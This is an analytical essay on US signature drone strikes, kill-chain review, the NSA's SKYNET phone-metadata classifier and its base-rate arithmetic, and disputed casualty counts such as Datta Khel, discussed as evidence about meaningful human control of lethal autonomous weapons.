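# What signature strikes show about meaningful human control of lethal AI

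## What are signature strikes, and why do they bear on autonomous weapons?

In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the targets are and chooses them because they match a pattern, or signature, associated with fighters, such as carrying arms at a known camp. In a personality strike, the attacker selects a named person in advance. Both terms come from the US drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

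The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki was a personality strike. Awlaki, an American-born preacher linked to al-Qaeda, was on the CIA's target list, and a CIA drone killed him in Yemen on 30 September 2011, according to a timeline by the newsroom ProPublica. In 2010, officials gave the *Los Angeles Times* an example of a signature strike, in which the targets were unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound in Pakistan. ProPublica later included the example in a list of reported signatures. Awlaki was targeted by name, but the people in the compound could be targeted for making the bomb, without anyone learning who they were.

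That is about as strict as a signature gets, and others on the same list are much looser. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading towards the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40." Most of the officials cited in the list spoke anonymously and the government published no criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how often the CIA relied on strict signatures rather than loose ones.

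Many signatures rest on a pattern of life, a record of a person's or place's routine built from surveillance over time. Cloud, in *Rules expand CIA drone use*, reported officials' claim that their cameras showed enough detail to watch for the routine arrival of particular vehicles, and that drones sometimes watched for days before anyone fired. So a signature strike need not be a snap judgement. Geographical Imaginations (2012), a blog on war and geography, also said that sustained watching from a distance, more than any sudden threat, often prompted these attacks.

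Signature strikes probably made up most US drone attacks in Pakistan between 2008 and 2010. In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, the legal scholar Heller (2013) wrote that they accounted for the vast majority of US drone attacks. A draft abstract of the article, posted on the law blog Opinio Juris as *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report that only 8% of some 500 "militants" killed in those years were top- or mid-level figures. This suggests that signature strikes were common but doesn't prove it, since the US may have known the identities of some low-ranking targets.

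### How the practice grew

The first US drone strike in Yemen, on 3 November 2002, had features of both personality and signature strikes. According to Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, an analyst at the National Security Agency recognised the voice of Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, on a satellite phone call from a moving car. The CIA fired, killing him and five others, and officials later admitted they had not known that one of the passengers, a US citizen, was in the car. Zenko calls this a signature strike. By the definitions used here it was a personality strike, since the target was picked out by name and voice, but it also killed people whom nobody had identified beforehand.

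The campaign in Pakistan began in June 2004 with al-Qaeda's leaders and then moved down the hierarchy to ordinary foot soldiers (Gregory 2016). Until 2008, Cloud's sources said, the CIA could in most cases kill only people whose names were on an approved list. Early that year the Bush administration let operators strike convoys that looked like those of fleeing leaders, provided they judged the risk to civilians low. It loosened the test again that summer. Zenko quotes an official who described the result to a reporter as "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard. If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." Reported strikes in Pakistan rose to more than 50 in 2009 and peaked at roughly 120 in 2010.

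Barack Obama inherited signature strikes, apparently without knowing it. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whom Zenko cites, the CIA's deputy director had to explain to him that the agency could see many "military-age males" on the ground without necessarily knowing who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me," but he let the strikes continue. The term "military-age males" covers men and older boys, and it has served as a stand-in for fighter status.

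Signature strikes spread to Yemen more slowly. In 2011 the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) asked for authority to make them there, and the White House refused. In April 2012 it partly granted the request, as Entous, Gorman and Barnes (2012) reported. The CIA and JSOC could now attack people they could not name if those people were plotting against the United States or other Western interests, or if their activities were significant enough to treat them as high-value targets. Previously, according to the Associated Press (2012), a long legal vetting process had to establish the identity of militants in Yemen. One defense official called the new authority "signature lite". "Every Yemeni is armed," a Yemeni intelligence official told Entous and colleagues, and he asked how the Americans could tell an armed Yemeni from a suspected militant.

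Officials discussed signature strikes constantly in private but hardly at all in public. Asked about them in April 2012, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, answered that he had been speaking about strikes on particular individuals. A year later, Zenko wrote in *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative* that the government had still never acknowledged making signature strikes. The CIA renamed them "terrorist attack disruption strikes" and then treated the new name as classified.

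The closest thing to an official admission of signature strikes is a set of rules that Obama approved in May 2013 and his administration released in 2016, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. One section sets the procedure for lethal force against "terrorist targets other than identified HVTs" (high-value targets). The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its "Playbook" For Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) reads this as the procedure for signature strikes. That reading is plausible, but the examples in the rules are objects, such as a vehicle carrying a bomb or a store of explosives, and the rules don't specify what evidence would be enough to strike.

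Since September 2025 the United States has also attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs, and officials have been more open about these strikes, at least with Congress. *'Enemy KIA'* (Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues) reports that Pentagon briefers spoke of a "target signature" and acknowledged that they did not know the names of the dead. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept that, according to the briefers, they did not need to know the names, because a connection to a listed organisation or an affiliate was enough (*Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*, 2025). The Pentagon's press secretary later claimed instead that intelligence had confirmed every person hit was a "narcoterrorist" (The Intercept, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with a Joint Staff officer's statement that some of the dead may have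 been victims of human trafficking (The Intercept, 2026). By 1 December 2026 the campaign had killed at least 249 people, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The best public view of one comes from a 2013 Pentagon study of JSOC's operations in Yemen and Somalia, which a source in the intelligence community leaked to The Intercept. The chain in the study is mainly for named targets. It runs roughly like this:

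1. Analysts look for a suspect. In Yemen and Somalia more than half of the intelligence for tracking people came from intercepted communications, so what an analyst had on the screen was often a "selector", such as a phone number that he took to be the suspect's.
2. The analysts condense the case into a short profile, the "baseball card", and put it in a folder with the operational details.
3. The folder goes up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary and the White House's senior security committees to the president, who approves or rejects the person as a target. This took 58 days on average.
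4. JSOC then has 60 days to strike. The regional command, the US ambassador and the CIA station chief must each agree to the actual attack, and so in principle must the host government. One objection stops it. The rules require "near certainty" that the target is present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict them.
5. A crew watches the drone's video and fires. The picture is detailed but narrow, and people who work with it compare it to looking through a soda straw, as ProPublica notes.
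6. Afterwards someone records who died. The leaker told The Intercept that the military entered unknown men as EKIA, "enemy killed in action", unless evidence later cleared them.

People decide at every step. Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot, spoke of "humans along the whole link", and nothing in the study suggests he was wrong. But these people see different information. The president sees a summary about a man, and the crew sees human figures on a screen. Only the analysts at the start handle much of the raw evidence, and even they may be following a phone without knowing who is carrying it. The leaker recalled cases in which the phone turned out, months or years later, to belong to the target's mother.

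A signature strike has no named target for the baseball card to describe, so senior officials can only approve a kind of target beforehand. Under the 2013 guidance they reviewed plans for striking such targets, and on The Intercept's reading, the president and the most senior committee considered a particular strike only when officials disagreed about it. Someone more junior then decides whether the people on a particular road fit the description. Using a pattern in place of an identity also changes the later steps. "Near certainty that the target is present" has a definite meaning when the target is Awlaki, but when the target is whoever fits the description, an official can meet that standard by looking again at the video used to judge the fit.

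Assessment after the strike suffers most. After a personality strike, someone can check whether the dead man was the named target, and sometimes he was not. A signature strike has no named target, so no one can make that check. *CIA Didn't Always Know Who Drone Strikes Killed* (NBC Los Angeles) reports that in the CIA's own records for Pakistan over 14 months, about one in four of the dead was listed as an "other militant", a label the agency used when it could not determine the person's affiliation. An organisation that keeps its records this way will have trouble finding out that a signature is unreliable.

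The CIA's chain was separate from JSOC's, and in Pakistan, where the signature strikes were most frequent, it is less well documented. For named targets, at least, the chain was short. A small group at the agency could put a person on the kill list, under authority that Bush granted and Obama extended. Being on the list did not guarantee careful review either. PBS published an account of one member of the group, who gave legal approval for killings and had trouble keeping the names straight because, he said, "all those names sound alike".

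### Rules of thumb, software scores and target profiles

Writers on this subject often run together three different ways of using a pattern to choose whom to kill.

Nearly all the signatures that officials have described are rules of thumb. An analyst has a rough idea of what fighters look like from the air and decides whether the people on the screen fit it. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told Cohen and colleagues that in the boat strikes, the military presumes a vessel is running drugs if it shows characteristics a, b and c. Such a rule need not be written down precisely, and two analysts may apply it differently. But an analyst can also notice something the rule left out, such as a child.

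Software can do the matching instead. It uses data such as phone records to score how closely each person resembles known fighters, then flags everyone above a threshold that someone has set. If a person still makes the formal decision to attack, the software is a decision-support system. It applies an exact rule the same way every time, to far more people than analysts could watch. But the person reviewing the result starts from a name or number that the software has already picked out.

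A weapon that fires by itself has a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings, perhaps a certain shape and heat, that makes it apply force. People write the profile and decide where and when to switch the weapon on. After that, no one looks at the particular target before the weapon hits it.

Signature strikes are mostly evidence about rules of thumb. The argument for applying the lesson to the other two is that in all three, choosing a description is separate from judging that someone meets it, and whoever meets it is attacked. How well the lesson applies depends on the target. A profile for tanks may work tolerably well because few civilians drive them, but a profile for people would face the Yemeni official's objection, since many civilians carry rifles and ride in pickup trucks.

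### What the strikes might show

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that people keep real, informed influence over each use of force, rather than just formally approving it.

The weakest version of a requirement for meaningful human control is that a human be involved somewhere in the process, and signature strikes involved many. If these people approved the strikes and their judgement still failed to keep the wrong people from being killed, then that version is too weak. Showing that their judgement failed requires evidence about who died and why the reviewers didn't prevent it. The argument also doesn't show that a machine acting alone would do better.

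Another reading is that the classification was incidental, and people died because governments chose loose rules and the intelligence was poor, as happens in wars without signature strikes. Considerable evidence supports this reading. The Bush administration deliberately lowered its standard in 2008, and the White House deliberately imposed a tighter one in Yemen. The misattributed phones that the leaker described were a hazard in hunting named men. In a paper quoted by The Intercept, the legal scholar Gregory McNeal attributes 70 percent of incidents of collateral damage in Iraq and Afghanistan to mistaken identification, a figure not limited to signature strikes. If this reading is right, the remedy is stricter policy and better intelligence, and signature strikes offer few lessons specific to autonomous weapons.

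The rival reading would not justify the weak rule, however. Human reviewers are supposed to catch bad policy and bad intelligence, and on that reading they did not. It holds that reviewers with those rules and that intelligence would have failed whether or not they knew the target's name, while on the other reading the pattern itself made the review worse, because confirming a pattern was easier than finding out who was there. To tell which reading is right, we would need to know whether reviewers with the same cameras and phone data made fewer mistakes when they were looking for a particular man.

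## How often is a target chosen from data wrong?

No published record allows that comparison, but leaked documents on one programme, SKYNET, contain enough figures to estimate how often a match would be wrong. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers. In the agency's best reported test, the software wrongly flagged only 0.008% of innocent phones. If Pakistan had 1,000 of these couriers, about nine in ten of the phones flagged at that setting would still have belonged to other people.

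### How the search worked

The figures come from NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. The analysts started from a handful of selectors that couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders had used, and asked whether they could find others that "behave similarly". They deliberately ignored who had been in touch with the known couriers, because they wanted strangers who used their phones in the same way. They searched some 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

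They worked from metadata, the record of a phone's calls, contacts and locations without the content of any conversation. From this they computed 80 features for each phone, describing its user's pattern of life, social network and travel, such as how many incoming calls the phone received in a day and how many different cell sites it connected to. The couriers moved around more than typical Pakistani phone users.

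A classifier turns such features into a single score, and every phone that scores above the chosen threshold counts as a match. The analysts' first classifier averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its closeness to that average. Their better one was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, built from a random part of the data, and a phone's score reflects how many trees classified it as a courier's.

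A random forest needs examples of both couriers' phones and other people's. The analysts had seven courier phones, each identified by a phone number paired with a SIM-card identity. For everyone else, they drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. To test the method, they trained the classifier on six of the courier phones and the random phones, then checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this until each courier phone had been held out once. Holding a phone out matters because a classifier can more or less memorise its training examples, so its success on those doesn't show how well it will classify new phones.

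The classifier's miss rate is the share of real targets it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of non-targets it flags. Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer non-targets but miss more couriers. The NSA analysts compared their methods at the threshold where each missed half the couriers. The simple average had a false alarm rate of 20% at best, which would have meant flagging 11 million phones. The random forest reduced the rate to 0.18%.

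Seven examples is very few, so the analysts searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier" to find more. They extracted the phone numbers, dropped those that were not mobiles and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added to the training data, the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate fell to 0.008%.

### What those rates mean across 55 million phones

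The false alarm rate is the share of innocent people whom the classifier wrongly flags. In a search of a whole country, nearly everyone is innocent, so even a low rate produces many false alarms. Out of 55 million phones, the classifier flags the phones of about 99,000 innocent people at a rate of 0.18%, and about 4,400 at 0.008%.

The slides contain no estimate of the number of real couriers, so suppose there were 1,000. The base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population being searched, would then be 1 in 55,000. With a 50% miss rate, the classifier would find 500 of the couriers. At the first setting it would flag 99,500 phones in total, and its precision, the share of flagged phones that belong to real targets, would be about 0.5%. At the second it would flag 4,900, and its precision would be about 10%.

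A general formula lies behind this. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, sets it out for software that US courts use to predict which defendants will turn violent before trial. Call the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f. Then:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + f(1 − b)]

This is easier to see in odds. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence. It is the share of real targets that the test flags divided by the share of non-targets that it flags. For SKYNET's better setting, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.00008, or 6,250. Before the search, the odds that a given phone belongs to a courier are about 1 to 55,000. A flag multiplies those odds by 6,250, raising them to roughly 1 to 9.

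Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of the courtroom tools at between 2 and 6. By the NSA's own figures, SKYNET's flags were about a thousand times stronger as evidence, but most would still have been wrong because couriers are so much rarer than violent defendants. The software would have needed a ratio of about 55,000 for even half its flags to be right.

The 1,000 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

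| Couriers assumed to exist | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

An estimate of 1,000 couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders seems generous, and 10,000 seems hard to believe. So if the reported rates are right, 10% is probably in the upper half of the plausible range.

Reading a low false alarm rate as a low chance that a flagged person is innocent is the base-rate fallacy. The US government had expert warning of this mistake in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council study of lie-detector screening for spies and other security threats. The study lists the base rate, the test's accuracy and its threshold as the three things that determine how many errors the test makes. According to figures in an appendix, if 1 in 1,000 or fewer of the people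 screened are serious threats, then even on optimistic assumptions the test flags at least hundreds of innocent people for each threat it catches.

The fallacy also makes quoted "error rates" easy to misread. Lavender, an Israeli system for listing suspected fighters in Gaza, was later reported to have an error rate of about 10%, meaning the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. That figure isn't comparable to SKYNET's 0.008%, which is the share of innocent people who were flagged.

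The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) attributed SKYNET to this fallacy. It allowed that the leak might show only part of the story, since many people found it hard to believe that nobody at the NSA had noticed. The slides don't contain the fallacy. The analysts never claimed in them that a flagged phone probably belonged to a courier, and they described their results as preliminary.

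### Are the reported rates believable?

Patrick Ball, a data scientist and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, questioned the NSA's rates used in the arithmetic so far. He told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* repeats his best-known remark, that if the analysts used the same records to train and test the model, their assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit".

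The testers held each courier out of the training data before testing the classifier on that courier, but it is unclear whether they also held out the 100,000 random phones. The slides mention 100,000 random selectors for training and 100,000 for testing, but don't show whether these were different phones. If they were the same, the classifier had already been trained to treat each of them as innocent, and its false alarm rate on new phones would be higher than the reported rate, perhaps much higher.

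Ball's point about insufficient data holds either way. With seven couriers, "half" puts the threshold at about the fourth-best courier's score. Even if the seven were a fair sample of all couriers, a standard 95% interval for the share of couriers above that threshold would run from about 18% to 82%. They may not have been a fair sample, since they were the couriers the agency had already found. If some of them worked together, holding out one phone also left a near-copy of it in the training data.

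The false alarm rate also rests on small numbers. A rate of 0.008% in a sample of 100,000 is eight phones. By chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about half that to nearly double, or about 2,000 to almost 9,000 false alarms across 55 million phones. The measured rate may also be too high, because with 1,000 couriers in the country, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include about two of theirs, and the analysts would have counted any they flagged as false alarms.

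The extra labels can be wrong. A phone number in a report that mentions a courier might belong to the courier, his brother, or a man the report clears. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, warn against a similar shortcut, in which an agency with too few confirmed terrorists trains its software on watch lists. These lists include many people by mistake, and the software learns to find more people like them. The three also point out that when there are many features and few known cases, some features will separate the groups by coincidence. That risk applies to SKYNET, which had 80 features and seven confirmed cases.

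The analysts had also kept only the scraped phones whose travel looked "interesting", then used them to train a classifier that uses travel data. That may have made the classifier better at finding couriers, or just better at finding phones that fit the analysts' existing idea of a courier. One measure in the NSA's table of results got worse after the change. The mean reciprocal rank, which is high when the held-out couriers come near the top of the list, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

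The agency had one piece of evidence from outside the laboratory test. After running the classifier on all 55 million selectors, the analysts counted how many of the highest scorers were "tasked", or already under surveillance by the agency. The version trained on the seven couriers had 1 tasked phone in its top 100 and 5 in its top 500. With the extra labels, the numbers rose to 6 and 21. Picking phones at random would have given 0.13 and 0.64 on average, so the final top 100 had 46 times as many as expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

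It does show that the classifier was detecting a real pattern. But being under surveillance doesn't prove that someone is a courier, or guilty of anything. If 0.13 in every 100 phones were tasked, the agency was already watching something like 70,000 phones in Pakistan, and few of those can have belonged to al-Qaeda's couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list of tasked high scorers included people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Analysts may also have chosen many of these phones for surveillance because of their owners' travel and contacts, in which case the software's high scores matched suspicions that analysts had already formed from much the same evidence.

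The remaining 479 of the top 500 were not under surveillance. Some may have been couriers nobody had noticed, and others may have been people who travel a lot. The agency could only find out by investigating them.

### What the scores were for

Press reports in 2016 suggested that the software might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, and The Reasoner took up the claim. But the agency may have intended the scores only to guide surveillance and investigation. Jim Treinen, a security researcher who shared some of Ball's worries, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to be advisory, with human analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

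The documents mostly support the reply. The analysts judged their classifier by how many surveillance targets it recovered. They were looking for couriers, who are more useful to an intelligence agency alive because they lead to the people they carry messages for. The CIA found Osama bin Laden by following one. Popular Science compared the 99,000 false matches with a count of just under 4,000 people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004, and concluded that the government could not have been treating every match as a threat. The magazine also cautioned that the agency might have since refined or abandoned the method.

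No public document shows that a SKYNET score alone caused a strike. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) called the programme's purpose unclear, and it still is. But phone data was used in strikes in general. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used its information about the people SKYNET identified.

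A wrong score can do only limited harm if it is used just as a lead and the next step can distinguish a courier from someone who resembles one.

### What a second check adds

In the better setting, the 4,900 matches were 500 couriers' phones and 4,400 phones belonging to innocent people. If the agency checks every match against a separate source, such as an informant who knows the owners, and the check passes 90% of the real couriers and 5% of the false matches, 450 couriers and 220 innocent people remain. Precision rises from 10% to about 67%.

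This second test is far weaker than the first, with a likelihood ratio of 18 against SKYNET's 6,250. It is still effective because the classifier has already removed nearly everybody else, so couriers are no longer rare among the phones being tested. A third of those who pass are still innocent, and how certain an attacker must be is a question for the law. The result also depends on the guessed number of couriers in the country. With 100 couriers, precision after both checks would be 17%, and with 10,000 it would be 95%.

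All this assumes that the second check is independent, meaning that it rejects 95% of innocent people even among those the classifier has wrongly flagged. Suppose instead that the reviewer checks whether the phone's travel history looks like a courier's. It usually will, because that is why the software flagged it. If this review passes 90% of the real couriers and 85% of the false matches, it leaves 450 couriers and 3,740 innocent people. Reviewing thousands of files has then raised precision only from 10.2% to 10.7%.

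A reviewer who only puts the software's score into words, such as by calling 0.97 "very suspicious", adds no information. Pollanen proves that rescaling a score without changing how it ranks people leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold the same. A person reading the same records can do better by noticing something the software ignored, such as daily calls to a newsroom, but that improvement comes from the new fact and wouldn't come from a second signature on the facts already used.

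Someone who matches a courier on many of the 80 features may still do so by accident. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how this can happen in a system that watches 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, an innocent person, who matches five on average, has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being flagged. A city of a million innocent people then produces about 226 false alerts. Correlated attributes make the problem worse, because they provide fewer separate pieces of evidence than they seem to. SKYNET's random forest did not simply count matches, so these figures don't apply to it, but the point about correlation does. Someone who travels for a living will connect to many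 cell sites, spend nights away and turn up in several cities, all for the same reason.

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a companion set of slides on the wider programme, describes the second check, a "human in the loop" who analyses travel reports, evaluates them, adds value and sets priorities. The recommended steps were to look for common routes and meeting places, find out which other phones were at those places at the same time, look for shared contacts and handsets, and repeat the procedure with the phones that turned up. Analysts were also to look for "sidekicks", phones that travelled together to the same city.

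Nearly all of these steps go back to the same phone records. A link to a known suspect was still new information, because the courier classifier had ignored such links. The final step, comparing the results with other known and suspected selectors, could also bring in intelligence gathered by other means. But the procedure as shown doesn't require anyone to find out what the phone's owner does for a living. Verhelst and colleagues argue that inaccurate surveillance software needs both substantial human supervision and cross-checking by different methods. The slides show human supervision but much less cross-checking by different methods.

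### The journalist at the top of the list

NSA analysts devoted a slide to the selector that SKYNET scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They wrote that it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. They labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once and reported for years on al-Qaeda and the Taliban. He "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation, and the presentation contains no evidence for the label, according to The Intercept. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda members saw him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with.

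Zaidan's phone records resembled a courier's because a reporter on that beat travels between the big cities and the border region, meets militants and takes their calls. He had also received bin Laden's tapes, one of them from a man with a half-covered face. "Our job as journalists is to reach out to everybody," he said in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. The classifier had measured Zaidan's behaviour correctly, but that behaviour was part of an innocent occupation.

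His case is therefore a different kind of error from the random coincidences in the arithmetic above. A false alarm rate is an average over the whole population, so it can be tiny overall but very high for the few people whose work looks like the signature. Pollanen gives an invented example in which 3% of the people in each of two groups are real offenders, but innocent members of one group show each warning sign 35% of the time rather than 15%, because the police watch them more closely. Of the people the same test flags, 64% are real offenders in the less-watched group and 11% in the other. Working as a war reporter would have much the same effect as being watched more closely, and presumably so would driving a lorry or trading across the border.

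The obvious second checks would not have cleared him either. An analyst who looked up his contacts would have found militants, and one who searched the government's terrorism database would have found him there. The slide carried his watch-list number, which The Intercept takes as a sign that the agency suspected him before SKYNET scored him. Analysts may have taken his contacts and his listing as confirmation from two separate sources, but if he was on the watch list because of his reporting, both sources reflected the same mistake.

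Zaidan may still have been a good lead. Bin Laden worried in 2010 that the Americans might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", without their knowledge, and an agency hunting bin Laden had an obvious reason to follow a man who sometimes met him. A high score could justify following Zaidan without being evidence that he was a member of al-Qaeda. A stricter threshold would not have helped him, because no phone on that route scored higher than his.

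## Who was killed in these strikes, and how do we know?

People killed in a drone strike can't deny, as Zaidan did, that they belonged to al-Qaeda, so outsiders have had to work out who they were from news reports, leaked records and interviews with survivors. According to the most thorough counts based on news reports, drone strikes in Pakistan in 2011 killed perhaps 450 to 670 people, including about 70 to 160 civilians. The CIA's records for nearly the same period list one civilian death.

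### Four counts of one year

Few of the people who counted the dead had been near the strikes. Pakistan closed its tribal areas on the Afghan border to outsiders, so international news agencies depended on local correspondents and on anonymous officials, mostly Pakistani. The correspondents often couldn't reach the site either. Three organisations compiled death tolls from these reports: the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London; the Long War Journal, a project of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies; and the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank.

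Grut and Shah (2012), in *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, checked the three organisations' counts. With a team at Columbia Law School, they reread the news stories the organisations had used for every reported strike in Pakistan in 2011 and recounted the deaths.

| Count for Pakistan, 2011 | Total killed | Militants | Civilians | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Law School | 456–661 | 330–575 | 72–155 | no such category |
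| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 473–669 | not counted | 68–157 | no such category |
| Long War Journal | 435 | 405 | 30 | no such category |
| New America Foundation | 366–599 | 331–524 | 3–9 | 32–66 |

The counts roughly agree on how many people died but not on who they were. Columbia's lowest figure for civilian deaths is 24 times New America's, although both groups relied largely on news reports.

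Part of the gap comes from how many reports each organisation read, and when. The Bureau usually used the most reports for each strike, while the Long War Journal often relied on one or two. The Bureau also sent its own researchers into Waziristan, where nearly all the strikes happened, and used court papers from victims' relatives. Early reports also go out of date. For a strike on a car on 15 June 2011, the Long War Journal relied on a report in the newspaper Dawn that five militants had been killed. On 17 June, Dawn identified four of the dead as civilians. *Living Under Drones* (2012), from Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, includes later interviews with people who had known the dead men. Among the dead were a driver for the state water and power authority and his cousin, a student.

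The rest of the gap comes from the rules for handling doubtful reports. New America counted a civilian death only if more than one outlet reported it. Reports of dead militants pass this test easily because the news agencies all quote the same few officials, but reports of dead civilians often fail it because relatives may talk to only one newspaper. When reports contradicted each other, New America listed the dead as "unknown". It introduced this category in August 2012, after Columbia had sent it a strike-by-strike critique. Until then it had listed at least 16 of the year's dead as "others", and Grut and Shah found reports of civilian deaths in every one of those strikes. The Long War Journal's editor chose the figure he thought most reliable, and civilian casualties were not his main subject.

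When reports conflicted about whether the dead were militants or civilians, Grut and Shah included them in both counts, with zero as the minimum and the full number as the maximum. Of the minimum of 330 militants, they considered 105 strongly identified, either by name or through an independent investigation. For at least 100 others, the only evidence that they were militants came from anonymous officials. Of the minimum of 72 civilians, they considered 56 strongly identified, 52 of them by name. Those 52 are more than the total number of civilians counted by either the Long War Journal or New America.

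The counting method produces some of this contrast. If an official said the dead were militants and nobody disagreed, they went into the lower figure. A villager who said the dead were civilians was usually contradicting an official, so those deaths needed better evidence to be included. As a result, many of the "militants" in these counts are people whom only an official described.

Grut and Shah stress that their figures are a count of reports and may be far from the true number of deaths. Villagers feared both the Taliban and Pakistan's intelligence service, so they had reasons to lie or keep quiet, and militants sometimes removed the bodies before anyone else arrived. Some strikes may have escaped notice. A strike on 26 October 2011 killed at least 13 people, but news of it came out two days later, when the wounded reached a hospital. PBS's *Study Suggests Majority of Those Killed in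 Pakistan Drone Strikes Are Militants* quotes a reporter who had counted bodies and graves himself and wrote that "even I can say very little for certain about what has happened."

The best check on the press counts comes from an Associated Press reporter who spoke to about 80 villagers at the sites of ten strikes. Center for Public Integrity's *New light on Pakistani drone wars death toll* reports that, according to the villagers, the strikes killed at least 194 people, of whom 138 were militants and 56 were civilians or tribal police. So the officials were right about most of the dead, and at some sites about all of them. According to Airwars' *Pakistan*, which reproduces the Bureau's list, the reporter confirmed that two strikes on 1 January 2011 killed 14 Taliban and no civilians. At other sites the officials were wrong. Associated Press' *AP investigation of US drone strikes in Pakistan*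 records that officials said a strike on 6 May 2011 killed only militants, but villagers counted six tribesmen among the 16 dead.

These ten strikes were among the deadliest of an 18-month period, so they are not a fair sample. The result also depends heavily on one strike, at Datta Khel, which killed 38 of the 56 civilians and police. In the other nine strikes, nearly 90% of the dead were militants.

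### Datta Khel

On the morning of 17 March 2011, about 40 men sat down in two circles in an open bus depot in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan. Survivors told Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law that the men were holding a jirga, an assembly of Pashtun elders, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Most of the men were maliks, tribal leaders whom the government appoints and pays, or khassadars, members of a local auxiliary police force. Four men from a Taliban group reportedly came too, because the elders could not settle the matter without them. According to a Pakistani brigadier, the maliks had told the local army post about the meeting ten days earlier. At about 10:45 a missile from a US drone hit one of the circles, and at least one more hit the other.

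The Associated Press put the death toll at 42, including the 38 civilians and tribal police. The Bureau obtained the names of 24 civilians. Pakistan's army chief condemned the attack on "a jirga of peaceful citizens". An unnamed American official told the *New York Times* that the dead were heavily armed men, that some were clearly connected to al-Qaeda, and that all had behaved like militants linked to it. US officials also said that about half as many people had died as the villagers claimed, based on how many they could see on the surveillance video.

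Engel and Windrem (2013) reported in *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes*, an NBC News investigation, that the CIA's classified records list 20 to 22 dead at Datta Khel, all as "other militants". A former US official told them it was a signature strike. New America classified the dead as "unknown". The Long War Journal reported 14 to 35 deaths and noted that accounts differed on whether the dead were militants or civilians. Grut and Shah considered 24 of the dead strongly identified as civilians, a third of their minimum count of civilian deaths for the year.

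The survivors' account is much better supported than the American one. It includes names and a reason for the meeting, and the Pakistani army backed it. Even an early Pakistani intelligence estimate of 12 or 13 Taliban fighters would account for less than a third of the dead counted by the Associated Press.

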